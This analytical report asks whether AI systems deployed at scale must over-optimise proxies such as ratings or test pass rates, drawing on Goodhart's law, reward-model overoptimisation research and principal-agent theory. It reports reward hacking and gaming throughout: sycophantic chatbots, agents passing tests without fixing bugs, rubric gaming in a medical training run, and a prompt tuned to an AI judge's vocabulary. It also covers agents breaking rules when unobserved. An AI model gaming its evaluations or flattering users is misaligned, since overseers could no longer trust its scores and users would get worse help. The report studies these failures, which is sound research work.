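# Is pressure to optimise narrow proxies inevitable in AI systems deployed at scale?

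## What the claim says and how optimisation pressure is measured

People who build chatbots, coding assistants and social media feeds want them to be useful, truthful or worth a user's time. Nobody can observe those qualities directly across millions of conversations, so developers tune their systems on things they can count, such as how often users press a thumbs-up button, how many return the next day, or how many automated tests the generated code passes. In this report, the goal is what the developer, the user or the public wants, and the proxy is the countable quantity that stands in for it.

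People use a proxy because it usually moves with the goal. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for high proxy scores. Some researchers make the inevitability claim, which is that this pressure has to grow during deployment and that the goal eventually suffers as a result. Deployment is the period in which a system serves real users and its developer keeps updating it in response to their use. In their view, a chatbot ends up flattering users, a coding assistant passes the tests without fixing the bug, and a feed fills with whatever people click on compulsively.

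### Three links, and three meanings of "inevitable"

The claim is a chain, and breaking any one link is enough to defeat it.

1. The measurement link: a system that serves many people has to be steered by a proxy.
2. The pressure link: pressure on that proxy grows with scale, and nobody can hold it back.
3. The harm link: past some point, more pressure on the proxy lowers the goal.

Few people dispute the measurement link, but it is easy to overstate, because a developer who relies on a proxy need not rely on it alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes how the maker of ChatGPT updates its models, lists spot checks by experienced staff alongside the numerical tests. These staff spend hours with a new model and judge whether it behaves well. But they see a tiny share of what users will see, and OpenAI treats even its formal evaluations as a proxy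 for usefulness. The argument for inevitability from incomplete measurement is that no practical set of checks covers everything people care about, so something always goes unmeasured, and a system under pressure will perform worse on it.

The pressure link is the economic part of the case. Its defenders argue that a company that declines to chase ratings or return visits loses users to competitors that chase them. Some critics reply that deployed systems are under much less pressure than this assumes. Others accept that the pressure exists but argue that it can be controlled, since customers can leave and legislators can impose penalties. Critics of the harm link argue that a developer can safely optimise a flawed proxy if its errors are of a benign kind, or if someone stops the optimisation in time.

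Writers also mean different things by "inevitable". In the strictest sense, the outcome is logically necessary because it follows from what measurement and optimisation are, whatever anyone does. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue for a version of this, calling reward hacking (scoring well by means that do not serve the goal) "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". A weaker claim is that the outcome is economically forced. A developer could hold back, but would lose so much that in practice none will. A still weaker claim is that harm is the default, meaning that it happens unless someone acts to prevent it.

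Different evidence bears on each sense of "inevitable". One coherent counterexample would refute the claim of logical necessity, and companies that hold back and prosper would refute the economic claim. Neither would refute the default claim, which leaves open how much prevention costs and who would pay. An argument that mixes these senses can support only the weakest one it relies on. For example, if a theorem establishes the measurement link but the pressure link depends on market forces, the conclusion is at most economically forced.

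### Goodhart's law

Most discussions of the harm link begin with an observation that the British economist Charles Goodhart made in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." People usually quote a broader version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities, which built on an earlier phrasing by Keith Hoskin.

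Goodhart's sentence is about a statistical relationship breaking down, and Strathern's is about a measure losing its value as a measure. Neither is about harm to the underlying goal. A measure can become useless while the thing it used to track stays the same or even improves, so showing that the goal is damaged takes a further argument about how the measure fails.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways that optimising a proxy can fail to serve the goal. In the regressional case, selecting for a high proxy value also selects for the noise that separates the proxy from the goal. In the extremal case, selection pushes the proxy to values so unusual that its ordinary relationship to the goal no longer holds. In the causal case, someone intervenes on the proxy, or on something connected to it, and the intervention breaks the proxy's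 relationship to the goal. In the adversarial case, other agents with their own aims know which measure is in use and act in ways that corrupt it.

Of these, Manheim and Garrabrant call only the regressional effect unavoidable, since every inexact measure contains some noise. It is also the mildest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the simplest version, in which the proxy equals the goal plus independent noise and both follow a bell curve. Each extra point of proxy then brings, on average, this much of the goal:

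variance of the goal ÷ (variance of the goal + variance of the noise)

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores ten points above average is only about five points better than average. The score overstates the improvement, but the fraction is always positive, so the goal keeps rising as long as the proxy does. *Constructing Goodhart*, a forum post, tries to build a model in which optimising the proxy is worse than not optimising at all, and finds this surprisingly hard. It concludes that "there is no Goodhart effect" without "much more substantive assumptions".

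This counts against the strictest reading of the inevitability claim, because the only unavoidable mechanism does not lower the goal's value under these assumptions. A fall has to come from one of the other three mechanisms, or from noise that produces extreme values more often than a bell curve would.

### A goal that rises and then falls

One such assumption is a trade-off, which a reader commenting on *Constructing Goodhart* illustrated with two quantities, x and y, constrained by x² + y² = 2. The developer wants to maximise x + y, but y is hard to measure, so the developer uses x as the proxy. For a chatbot, x might be how pleasing an answer is and y how accurate it is, and the equation would represent the limit of what the model can deliver.

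| x (the proxy) | y (unmeasured) | x + y (the goal) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 1.95 |
| 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |

As x rises from 0, the goal climbs from 1.41 to 2 at x = 1, then falls back to 1.41 at x = √2 (about 1.41). Beyond x = 1, the proxy still improves while the goal declines, which is over-optimisation. A developer who can see only x cannot tell where the goal peaked. Along the circle, the goal changes at a rate of 1 − x/y for each unit of x, so the decline steepens as y approaches zero, and the last gains in the proxy reduce the goal by far the most. Between x = 1.4 and the end of the curve, the proxy gains about 0.014 and the goal loses about 0.19.

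Full optimisation can leave the developer worse off than before, depending on the starting point. If x starts at 0, the goal's value ends where it began, but if x starts at 0.5, the value drops from 1.82 to 1.41.

A reply to the same comment explains why anyone would have trusted x to begin with. It supposes that the system can be anywhere inside the circle as well as on it. In the interior, raising x while y stays fixed always raises the goal, so x looks like an excellent proxy. The trade-off appears only at the edge. The post argues that real organisations mostly operate at the edge, because people quickly make any improvement that has no downside. It illustrates this with the old story of Soviet nail factories, which planners judged by the number of nails. Counting nails works well for deciding how many machines to buy, since more machines make more nails of the same kind, but badly for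 choosing the mould, because a smaller mould produces more nails of worse quality.

The circle can also grow. If a more capable model doubles the radius, the developer who ignores y altogether ends with a goal value of 2.83, which beats the 2 that perfect balance achieved on the old circle. Products can therefore get better every year while developers over-optimise, so a rising goal value is weak evidence that nobody is over-optimising.

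### How developers train a chatbot and change it after release

A chatbot begins as a base model, which has learned to continue text. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of good answers, written by people or by other models. People then compare answers and mark the one they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot more likely to give answers with a high predicted rating. OpenAI explained in an early technical post that it wants to optimise for helpfulness and accuracy, but judging either takes careful human checking, so it uses the reward model's predictions as a proxy.

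Current practice mixes several such signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers, and it describes choosing and weighting these signals as difficult. The method is still in use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, lists changes to how answers were graded during reinforcement learning among the improvements that made the model better aligned. Mixing signals narrows the gap between proxy and goal but doesn't close it, and the weights matter. In April 2025, an update that included a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it told users what pleased them.

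Optimisation pressure continues once users have access to a model. Before a full launch, OpenAI runs A/B tests, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their ratings, choices between paired answers and usage patterns with those of other users. The results determine which version the company keeps, so the tests apply pressure towards whatever it compares, even though they don't change the model itself.

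Developers can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line added to its coding agent's prompt on 16 April 2026 to cap the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had found no problems, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. In March the company had also lowered the agent's default amount of reasoning to cut delays, a change it reversed a month later when users complained. Both changes reduced something easy to measure (length, waiting time) at the expense of something harder to measure.

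The most direct route is to retrain on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the code editor company Cursor does this with its Composer model. Cursor serves a version to users, converts their responses into rewards, updates the model's weights, runs a set of tests and deploys the result, as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor also makes Tab, an autocomplete model that handles over 400 million requests a day. In a post about Tab, it called its approach unusual and wrote that most other providers rely on fixed datasets or paid raters and release a new model every few months. Developers operating at scale have the data for constant retraining, but may not use it that way.

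### KL divergence as a measure of pressure

To put a number on how hard a process has pushed a model, researchers commonly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the tuned model and the model it started from. If the starting model gives an answer y with probability p(y) and the tuned model gives it with probability q(y), then

KL = the average of ln( q(y) / p(y) ), over answers y drawn from the tuned model.

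The result is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the tuned model more often produces answers that the original rarely would. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If someone samples from the original until an answer falls into a class that it produces one time in a hundred, that selection amounts to ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

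The simplest way to apply pressure is best-of-n sampling: draw n answers, score each with the reward model and keep the highest. This resembles picking from the top 1/n of all answers, which would cost ln n nats, but it is slightly less selective. Place every possible answer on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) by its rank. An ordinary draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale, while the best of n lands at position u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives ln n + (n−1) times the average of ln u, and the average of ln u is −1/n. So the divergence is

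ln n − (n−1)/n.

For n = 16, this is about 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits. For n = 1,000, it is 5.9 nats. Reaching 10 nats takes an n of around 60,000, so the compute needed for brute-force selection grows quickly.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However large n becomes, selection can at most choose the better answer every time, which is a move of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is so improbable that n draws almost never repeat one, which is plausible for long replies but not for yes-or-no answers.

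Gao and colleagues used this measure to study how optimising a proxy affects the intended goal in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgement is too expensive to collect at every step, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised against the smaller models, the large model's score rose at first and later declined. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, d(α − βd) fitted the curve for best-of-n, and d(α − β ln d) fitted it for reinforcement learning, where α captures the early gains and β the later losses. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. They attribute the decline mainly to the extremal mechanism. For example, a reward model trained on comparisons that longer answers tended to win may keep rewarding length well after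 extra length has stopped helping.

The setup measures how far the imitation departs from the rater, so it cannot detect when the rater prefers the wrong answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that do not train a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the true score.

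For the early summarisation work and similar tasks, OpenAI put the turning point at around 10 nats of KL under reinforcement learning. That figure does not carry over to other methods as a safety limit, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the two. A model can drift a long way in directions unrelated to the score, or change very little overall but in exactly the respect that the score rewards.

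That limitation matters more after release than during training. A new line in a system prompt can change the wording of every reply, which would produce a large divergence even though nobody searched for a higher rating. An A/B test that favours a slightly warmer tone selects for what users click, but might produce almost no divergence.

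## The case for inevitability from incomplete measurement

Economists worked out the core of this argument for human employees decades before anyone applied it to AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the test left out. A bonus for one task encourages effort on it, but also draws attention away from other tasks, because the worker gives up more pay for every hour spent on them.

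Holmstrom and Milgrom's clearest result concerns a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can check whether the work finishes on time, but cannot measure courtesy or care over details. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done without any care is worth nothing, however quickly it is finished, and that the contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Under a flat fee, the contractor gains nothing by favouring speed over care and will divide the time as the homeowner asks. The flat fee is therefore the best contract, because any bonus for punctuality would make speed pay better than care, and the contractor would put all the time into speed.

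Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why strong incentives are rare inside firms. Their main remedy is to weaken the incentive. The harder it is to measure one task, the less an employer should pay for results on another task that competes with it for attention. They also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to someone else. Fast-food chains fit the theory. Franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned outlets typically get no bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees also own the long-term value of their outlets, which gives them a reason to look after things that this month's sales don't capture.

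The model gives the inevitability claim only conditional support. In it, strong incentives on an incomplete measure do damage, but a sensible employer responds by using weak ones. AI developers can do something similar, for example by training for fewer steps or giving user ratings less weight. Anyone who thinks the harm is inevitable has to explain why developers won't do this. Incomplete measurement doesn't explain it, though competition might.

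### A theorem about AI agents

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) drew the parallel between contracts and AI. Someone who writes a contract and someone who designs a reward function both have to translate what they intend into something they can implement, and both lose part of it on the way. Wang and Huang turned the parallel into a theorem. They start from five axioms, which they think no alignment researcher should be able to deny:

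1. Quality has several dimensions, such as accuracy, tone and brevity. Call their number N.
2. The evaluation has fewer dimensions than that. Call this number K.
3. The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a finite budget of effort, such as computation, to divide among the qualities.
5. Tools interact. An agent with T tools has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where α is the share of tool pairs that matter in combination.

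The main result uses the first four, but a further assumption does much of the work. Wang and Huang suppose that the agent divides its effort as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities, with these effective weights:

measured quality: λ × (its weight in the score) + (1 − λ) × (its true weight)

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ) × (its true weight)

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the score drives the agent's behaviour. The rest comes from the developer's goal, which the agent has absorbed. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing how the agent behaves with and without an evaluation. They also assume that more effort on a quality always improves it, with diminishing returns.

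Their Proposition 1 is that the agent puts less effort into the unmeasured qualities than the developer would want, and that the result is worth less than the ideal division of the same effort. The ratio of effective weight to true weight is 1 − λ for an unmeasured quality and higher for a measured one. The agent divides its effort so that the last unit put into each quality brings the same weighted return. If an unmeasured quality received its ideal share or more, every measured quality would have to receive more than its ideal share, and the total would exceed the budget. The unmeasured quality therefore gets less than its ideal share, and because only one division is ideal, the result is worth less.

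There is a loss only if the ideal allocation includes some effort on the unmeasured quality, a condition that the proposition as stated omits. Suppose each quality equals ln(1 + effort), the budget is 1, and the unmeasured quality has a tenth of the measured one's true weight. The ideal is then to spend the whole budget on the measured quality. The agent does this anyway, so nothing is lost. Wang and Huang's stricter version excludes such cases by assuming that the first small amount of effort on any quality is extremely productive.

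### Distortion and net harm

Suppose a developer values the pleasantness and accuracy of an answer equally. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, e₁ for pleasantness and e₂ for accuracy, and total effort is 1. The score measures only pleasantness, with a weight of 1. If the score drives half the behaviour (λ = 0.5) and the developer's values drive the rest, the effective weights are 1 for pleasantness and 0.5 for accuracy. The agent therefore maximises √e₁ + 0.5√e₂. At the maximum, 1/√e₁ = 0.5/√e₂, so pleasantness gets four times as much effort as accuracy, a split of 0.8 to 0.2. The value to the developer is √0.8 + √0.2 = 1.34, compared with 1.41 for an even split.

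| λ | Effort on pleasantness | Effort on accuracy | Value | Loss against the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.41 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.41 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.34 | 5.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.09 | 22.6% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 29.3% |

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of lowering λ works well here. Cutting λ from 0.5 to 0.1 removes nearly all of the loss, although the loss never reaches zero. Wang and Huang also recommend lowering λ, along with measuring more qualities, and argue that each step makes the other more worthwhile.

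Wang and Huang call the ratio of effective to true weight the distortion index, and they want developers to compute it before release to predict what an agent will overdo. If raters struggle to tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing error, the reward model will overweight satisfaction, and the index will predict sycophancy. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, built a version of the index into a software library for inspecting reward models. Wang and Huang tie excess effort to an index above 1, but in the example, pleasantness has an index of exactly 1 and still gets 0.8 of the effort instead of 0.5. Whether a quality gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities.

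A more capable model might double the budget. The split would stay at four to one, and the value would rise from 1.34 to 1.90, against an ideal of 2. The user would be much better off, even though the absolute loss would grow from 0.07 to 0.10. Even if the model also began optimising only the score (λ = 1), the value would be 1.41, still above the original 1.34.

So an outcome can be distorted, meaning that it falls short of what the same effort could have achieved, without being a net harm, meaning that it is worse than no optimisation at all. Wang and Huang prove only distortion. Their model has no realistic version of "no optimisation", because an agent with λ = 0 already pursues the developer's goal perfectly, which a real model does not do before tuning. If the untuned model put only half of its effort to use, split evenly, its value would be 2√0.25 = 1, and tuning would raise that to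 1.34 despite the distortion.

Wang and Huang accept that the developer's welfare rises with the agent's capability in the range where they analyse a fixed evaluation. Their argument for net harm depends on the conjecture that, past some threshold, a capable agent would gain more from producing work that is hard to evaluate than from producing better work, and that value might then fall as capability rises. They give a partial analysis of this conjecture and say they have not proved it.

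### When neglect makes things worse than before

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, do compare the outcome with the starting point. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and gives an AI system a fixed proxy that depends on only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between attributes, and each attribute has a minimum value. They prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute has reached its minimum. If one had not, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resources to improve something in the proxy, and score higher. This result is harsher than Wang and Huang's because the system optimises only the proxy and gives no weight to the person's full goal, as if λ were 1.

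Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving an omitted attribute to its floor need not be a disaster. Their second theorem gives two conditions under which it would be. The first is compactness, which roughly means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. They show that, given compactness, for any level of value there is a floor that would let optimisation push the outcome below that level.

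They illustrate the model with a recommender system. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values must sum to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Maximising the proxy raises each of these to about 7.1 and reduces diversity and well-being to zero, for a total of 14.1. The best possible total is 20, with each value at 5. Whether this is a net harm depends on the starting point. A feed that began at 1, 1, 7 and 7 falls from a total of 16 to 14.1, while one that began at 1, 1, 5 and 5 rises from 12 to 14.1, even though it loses all its diversity and well-being.

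Neth makes the same kind of objection in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper about this model. The theorem establishes that things would go badly if the floors were low, but the floors might not be low. Neth also finds compactness too demanding, since it rules out any goal with a limit on how bad things can get, and over-optimisation can happen with such goals too.

Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that the best achievable state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its floor. If it holds, full optimisation of the proxy falls short of the best outcome. This condition failed in the ln(1 + effort) example. Actual Balance, which is stronger, requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every achievable state with that attribute at its floor would be worse than today's. If it holds, full optimisation of the proxy ends in net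 harm.

Actual Balance seems plausible for a chatbot. Most users would rather keep today's chatbot than have one with no accuracy, however charming. But the theorem is about complete optimisation of a fixed proxy, and neither Neth nor Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can say how soon the decline comes. Developers stop well before the limit, and they change the proxy between releases. The theorem is therefore a reason for them to stop in time, but it does not show that they will fail to do so.

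Net harm can also occur well short of the limit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions and scored against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. In this run, a strong separate model, the verifier, checked each criterion. Three leading AI models then compared answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. The study's explanation is that training can improve what a rubric lists while degrading what it omits, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness.

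The comparison is with the model before training, so this is evidence of net harm as well as distortion. But the judges were AI models, and their overall preference is itself a proxy for what doctors or patients would want. We also can't tell from one run how often this happens.

### More tools, less coverage

Wang and Huang argue in Proposition 2 that the problem grows as an agent gains tools. Each new tool adds at least one quality to evaluate, such as whether the agent used it properly. It may add another for each tool it combines with, such as whether the agent passed the right search result to the code interpreter. The number of qualities therefore grows with the square of the number of tools. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly, the share of qualities evaluated falls toward zero.

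Suppose half of all tool pairs interact, and the developer can run five checks per tool. With 10 tools there are about 33 qualities to check, and 50 checks cover them all. With 100 tools there are 2,575 qualities and 500 checks, so coverage falls to 19%. With 1,000 tools it falls to 2%. Coverage depends heavily on how many pairs interact. If only one pair in a hundred does, coverage is still complete at 100 tools and about 83% at 1,000.

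The condition on the evaluation budget is economic. Wang and Huang argue that each new tool costs about the same to connect but more to test than the last, because it must be tested against all the existing tools, and that no developer will keep paying the rising cost. They call spending that grows quadratically with the number of tools technically possible but unsustainable, and say that nobody has observed it in a deployed system. They may well be right, but this part of the argument is then a claim about what developers will pay for, so by the standard set out earlier it can show at most that the outcome is economically forced.

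There is a more serious gap. Wang and Huang go on to conclude that distortion rises as coverage falls, and they cite Proposition 1 for this. Proposition 1 establishes that some distortion exists whenever coverage is incomplete, which is a different matter. In their own model, distortion can shrink as coverage falls. Take many equally valued qualities with square-root returns and λ = 0.5, and compare two ways of setting the score's weights:

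| Share of qualities measured | Loss if each measured quality keeps a score weight of 1 | Loss if the score's total weight stays fixed and falls on fewer qualities |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 44.5% |
| 2% | 0.9% | 72.5% |

In the middle column, the score pulls effort toward so few qualities that the rest are barely affected. In the right-hand column, the total score weight equals the total true weight of all the qualities, so the pull on each measured quality grows as their number falls, and the loss becomes severe. Training a coding agent only on whether the tests pass looks more like the right-hand column, so the worry is reasonable. But it depends on an assumption about how concentrated the pressure is, which the five axioms don't supply. Wang and Huang suggest checking the prediction directly by giving one model more and more tools and measuring the qualities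 that nobody evaluates.

### Can one score reflect everything?

Wang and Huang argue that a developer can't avoid the problem in Proposition 2 by having a single evaluator grade the agent's whole performance instead of listing thousands of qualities. Their reason is that such a grade is one number, so K = 1, which makes the loss of information as large as it could be. The agent can then optimise in only one direction, and everything at right angles to that direction is uncontrolled.

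That answer confuses how much information a score carries with whether it ranks outcomes correctly. In the two-quality example, suppose the score is pleasantness plus accuracy. The second axiom still holds as written, because one number covers two qualities. Yet the agent's effective weights now match the true weights, so it splits its effort evenly and reaches the ideal 1.41 whatever λ is. The uncontrolled directions are swaps between pleasantness and accuracy that leave their sum unchanged, and the developer is indifferent to those too. Wang and Huang's proof works only if some qualities get no weight in the score, which is a stronger assumption than having fewer numbers than qualities.

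The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) hypothesises that reward hacking arises from compression. Evaluators give the same score to behaviours that differ in ways people care about, and training then amplifies the behaviours that exploit this. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, accepts much of this account but argues that compression alone doesn't prove that hacking must occur. A single score can perfectly represent the ordering that a task needs, and a score that is always wrong by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly. Wahi argues that hacking also requires missing or misjudged information and an optimiser able to exploit it.

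The summed score is a counterexample to the claim of logical necessity. What remains of Wang and Huang's answer is an empirical claim that nobody has such a score for anything as complicated as a helpful conversation. That seems right. Wahi describes a production system in which a change to the prompt raised the pass rate that an AI judge awarded for the system's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had merely adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. (This is another case of a proxy improving without any net harm, at least on the quality that Wahi reports.)

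In the medical study, judges without a rubric noticed a decline that judges with one missed, so an overall verdict can capture more than a rubric does. But nobody had trained the model against those verdicts. Doing so would favour responses that the judges mistakenly rate highly, and the damage would depend on how large the judges' errors can get, especially on whether their distribution has a heavy tail.

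Qualities also tend to improve together, which shrinks the loss. Wang and Huang give the example of reasoning effort that improves both accuracy and coherence. They argue that the distortion still persists as long as some unmeasured quality is imperfectly correlated with every measured one. The two-quality example partly supports this. If a fifth of the effort spent on the measured quality also counts toward the unmeasured one, the agent achieves 1.45 against an ideal of 1.50, a loss of 3.5% instead of 5.1%. But if half of it counts, the ideal is to put all the effort into the measured quality. The agent does this, so the loss disappears even though the correlation is still imperfect. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly found that the case for rewarding teachers for test scores gets stronger when teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking.

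How much distortion to expect therefore depends on which qualities the score misses and whether optimising the score improves them anyway. Accuracy and coherence may well improve together, but accuracy often conflicts with flattery, because the accurate answer is sometimes one the user doesn't want.

### Is using a proxy the mistake?

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has argued that people go wrong when they let a simplified metric replace a rich value, because the metric distorts what they care about. Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but doesn't think the use of a proxy is enough to explain it, since people often cannot act on the full value at all.

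A proxy is sometimes the better choice. Neth compares the value used up in finding and pursuing the true goal with the value lost by pursuing a proxy instead. In the two-quality example, the developer should make the score complete if doing so uses up at most 0.07 in value, and should otherwise accept the distortion. Neth attributes the problem to maximising a fixed proxy without limit, and writes that proxies "might be okay if you don't optimize too hard".

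Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two ways to avoid optimising too hard. One is to have the system leave every attribute the proxy omits unchanged, which they admit is difficult when nobody has a full list. The other is to revise the proxy at regular intervals so that it covers the attributes that matter most at the time. They prove that revision keeps improving the outcome until the attributes in the proxy no longer matter more than those outside it, provided the system wastes no resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. Combining the two approaches leads to the best achievable state.

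Neth objects that this assumes knowledge and measurement abilities that people lack. To revise the proxy correctly, they would have to know how much each attribute matters at every point and be able to measure whichever attributes the proxy needs next, in which case they would hardly need a proxy.

Neth's own proposal, "chill optimization", requires less. The developer optimises the best available proxy, stops when things seem to be getting worse overall, builds a better proxy and starts again. This won't necessarily find the best outcome, and the first round may already do some harm. The developer still needs to know whether the goal is rising or falling, though not by how much. Neth concedes that this is hard too, because the effects can arrive late and a decline may have causes unrelated to the optimisation.

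## The case for inevitability from competition

Neth's advice to stop optimising when things get worse, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to keep incentives weak, both assume a developer who is free to follow them. The argument from competition is that AI developers lack this freedom, because users and revenue would move to any rival that kept optimising the proxy. Even if every developer fully understood over-optimisation and knew how to avoid it, competition could still prevent them from doing so.

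### From measurable goals to selection

*What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019), a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes where this might lead. Goals that people can measure are easier to pursue than goals they can't, and machine learning widens the gap. As many specialised systems each get better at their own measurable goal, society as a whole pushes those measures past the point where they track what people want. No single system has to malfunction. In the comments, Christiano explained that he was picturing developers who try to make their systems safe and succeed in avoiding obvious disasters. The results would still look fine to people watching videos of them, and seeing the problem would require facts too complicated for a human to follow.

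Carl Shulman objected in the same discussion that this halfway state is unstable. He argued that people with fairly well aligned AI would use it to build better aligned AI, and would "collectively largely reverse things like Facebook click-maximization manipulation". If they had lost the power to do that, things would get much worse than Christiano's first scenario. Christiano's own median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so he was describing a threat, not an inevitability. But acting collectively is difficult even with better AI, because each platform that gives up clicks bears the loss alone.

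Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that in such a situation the developers' intentions may matter less than which systems spread. Natural selection can happen without genes, as long as three conditions identified by the biologist Richard Lewontin hold: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI products plausibly meet all three, since companies offer different assistants, build new versions from old ones, copy their rivals' successes, and gain or lose users.

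Small differences in growth compound. Suppose a flattering assistant and a candid one start with equal numbers of users, and the flattering one's user base grows by 10% with each release while the candid one's grows by 5%. The flattering assistant has 61% of their combined users after ten releases and 91% after fifty.

But if the growth rates were swapped, the candid assistant would win by the same margin. Lewontin's conditions establish that whatever spreads faster becomes more common, but they don't determine which traits spread faster. Hendrycks lists both being useful and only appearing useful as traits that could help an AI system spread. In one of his examples of selection outside biology, web browsers, the better product won. Internet Explorer had Microsoft's monopoly behind it, but users left because they kept running into errors and broken pages and had other browsers to switch to.

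Hendrycks argues more specifically that selection will favour bad behaviour. One AI agent might be instructed never to break the law, while another may break it when it won't get caught or when the fine is smaller than the profit. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will generally do better. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies similar reasoning to AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors. The added intelligence helps the systems spread, but people lose some control over them.

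The argument about options is sound within limits, but Hendrycks's own wording includes an exception, which is that the extra options are worthless if fines exceed profits. They can also be a handicap when other people know about them, since a customer may prefer to deal with an agent that cannot cheat. Hendrycks is mainly concerned with future agents that act with little supervision, and he allows that unprecedented coordination could stop the process.

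Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that people would keep the power to impose such fines. In their account, the economy and the state serve human interests partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because companies and governments need human workers. If AI replaces the workers, people lose income and bargaining power, and both kinds of influence weaken. Companies that insist on strict human oversight fall behind those that hand decisions to AI, which can then spend their profits on influencing lawmakers and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement "will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

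This matters for the inevitability claim because most remedies for harmful competition rely on customers or governments. But it is a forecast about a long process, and it concerns the loss of human influence in general, which could happen without anyone over-optimising a chatbot's ratings. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of US GDP, so customers still had plenty of leverage at the time of writing. For the chatbots and feeds of the next few years, it matters more whether customers use that leverage to reward restraint or punish it.

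### When restraint loses

Customers punish restraint only under certain conditions. One is that the quality a developer neglects must be hard to see. A traveller notices when an assistant books the wrong flight, but someone who asks whether they were right to quarrel with their sister cannot easily check the answer and may have only its pleasantness to judge by.

Users must also be able to switch products easily. If users stay put, a rival that optimises the proxy harder takes none of them from a company that holds back. Easy switching normally protects customers, as it did with browsers, as long as they can tell good products from bad. When they can see only the proxy, easy switching moves them faster to whichever product scores highest on it.

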